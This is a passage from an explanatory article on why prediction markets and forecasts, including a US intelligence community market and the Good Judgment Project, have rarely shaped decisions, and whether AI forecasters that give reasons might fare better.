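Hanson's less flattering explanation is that markets remove excuses. A manager who ignored a forecast of a 90% chance of delay can't say later that nobody expected it.

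The benefits may also have been too small to notice. Suppose a firm makes 20 big decisions a year and half of them turn out well. If better forecasts raised that to 60%, it would expect 12 successes instead of 10. Luck alone typically moves the total by about two, so after a year the managers couldn't tell whether the forecasts had helped. Yagudin and colleagues are much more confident that markets fail to catch on than they are about why. They advised against internal markets in most cases.

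From 2010 to 2020, the US intelligence community ran a prediction market on its classified network, where 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts. Samotin and colleagues report that these were more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports. But one official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence estimates had ever cited the market. The Good Judgment Project's forecasts were even more accurate than the market's, and none of the officials knew of any attempt to include them in finished reports.

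Samotin's team interviewed 25 people with experience of national security work and sorted their explanations into five groups. An answer could count towards more than one group.

| Obstacle | Interviewees who raised it |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 15 |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities | 14 |
| Doubts about accuracy, or not knowing about it | 12 |
| Difficulty of use | 2 |
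| Lack of transparency | 2 |

No office was responsible for getting analysts to use the forecasts, and some analysts may have feared a record of their mistakes. One had assumed the market was for bored colleagues without real jobs. Most interviewees had links to forecasting projects, so they may have been more sympathetic to the idea than their colleagues. Their explanations for the market's failure are also opinions and may be mistaken.

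Schwarz puts more weight on the lack of reasons given with forecasts. In *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* (2024), he writes that executives, journalists and academics often reject a bare probability because they want the facts, arguments and models behind it. The interviews only partly support his view. Just two interviewees blamed a lack of transparency for the market's failure. But when Samotin's team asked what should accompany a probability in a report, most wanted to know about the method, and some asked who had made the forecasts or how accurate earlier ones had been.

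AI forecasters already give reasons, as FutureSearch's did for its forecast on colds. They also don't need thousands of employees to take part, and they can reach people through chatbots that people already use. Schwarz now thinks getting forecasts to people is a bigger problem than producing them, and told Collier that within five years people will get forecasts from their AIs.

This should work well for individuals and small firms, where the person who reads the forecast also makes the decision. It helps much less with bureaucratic politics. An official who fears a record of her mistakes has as much reason to fear an AI's forecast as a crowd's, since either could later show that she ignored a warning.

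Agencies could change those incentives. Fifteen of the 25 interviewees supported requiring analysts to mention the crowd's forecasts and explain any disagreement, though others feared analysts would treat this as a formality. Many thought success depended on a senior official who wanted the forecasts and controlled a budget. One said a few stories of forecasts that had changed a leader's decision would do more than any rigorous study of accuracy. That may be true, but such stories would be poor evidence of whether the forecasts help.

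Alexander is pessimistic about politics. Governments already adopt policies that no honest expert supports, and he doubts that another expert will make a difference just because it is a machine. He sees people who build AI systems repeat claims online that those systems would immediately correct. He also kept his hopes for the treaty after seeing the forecasts, because he thought the question was outside what AI forecasters do well. He may be right, but he admits that he rejected the forecasters the first time they seriously challenged his worldview. He still thinks trust could grow over many years if AI makes some really good calls.

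Schwarz doesn't expect institutions to change quickly either. He thinks transformative AI will arrive before people learn to think in probabilities, which is one reason he wants to slow AI development. He is trying to sell forecasts to governments, but if he is right about the timing, they will make their most important decisions about AI without using them.
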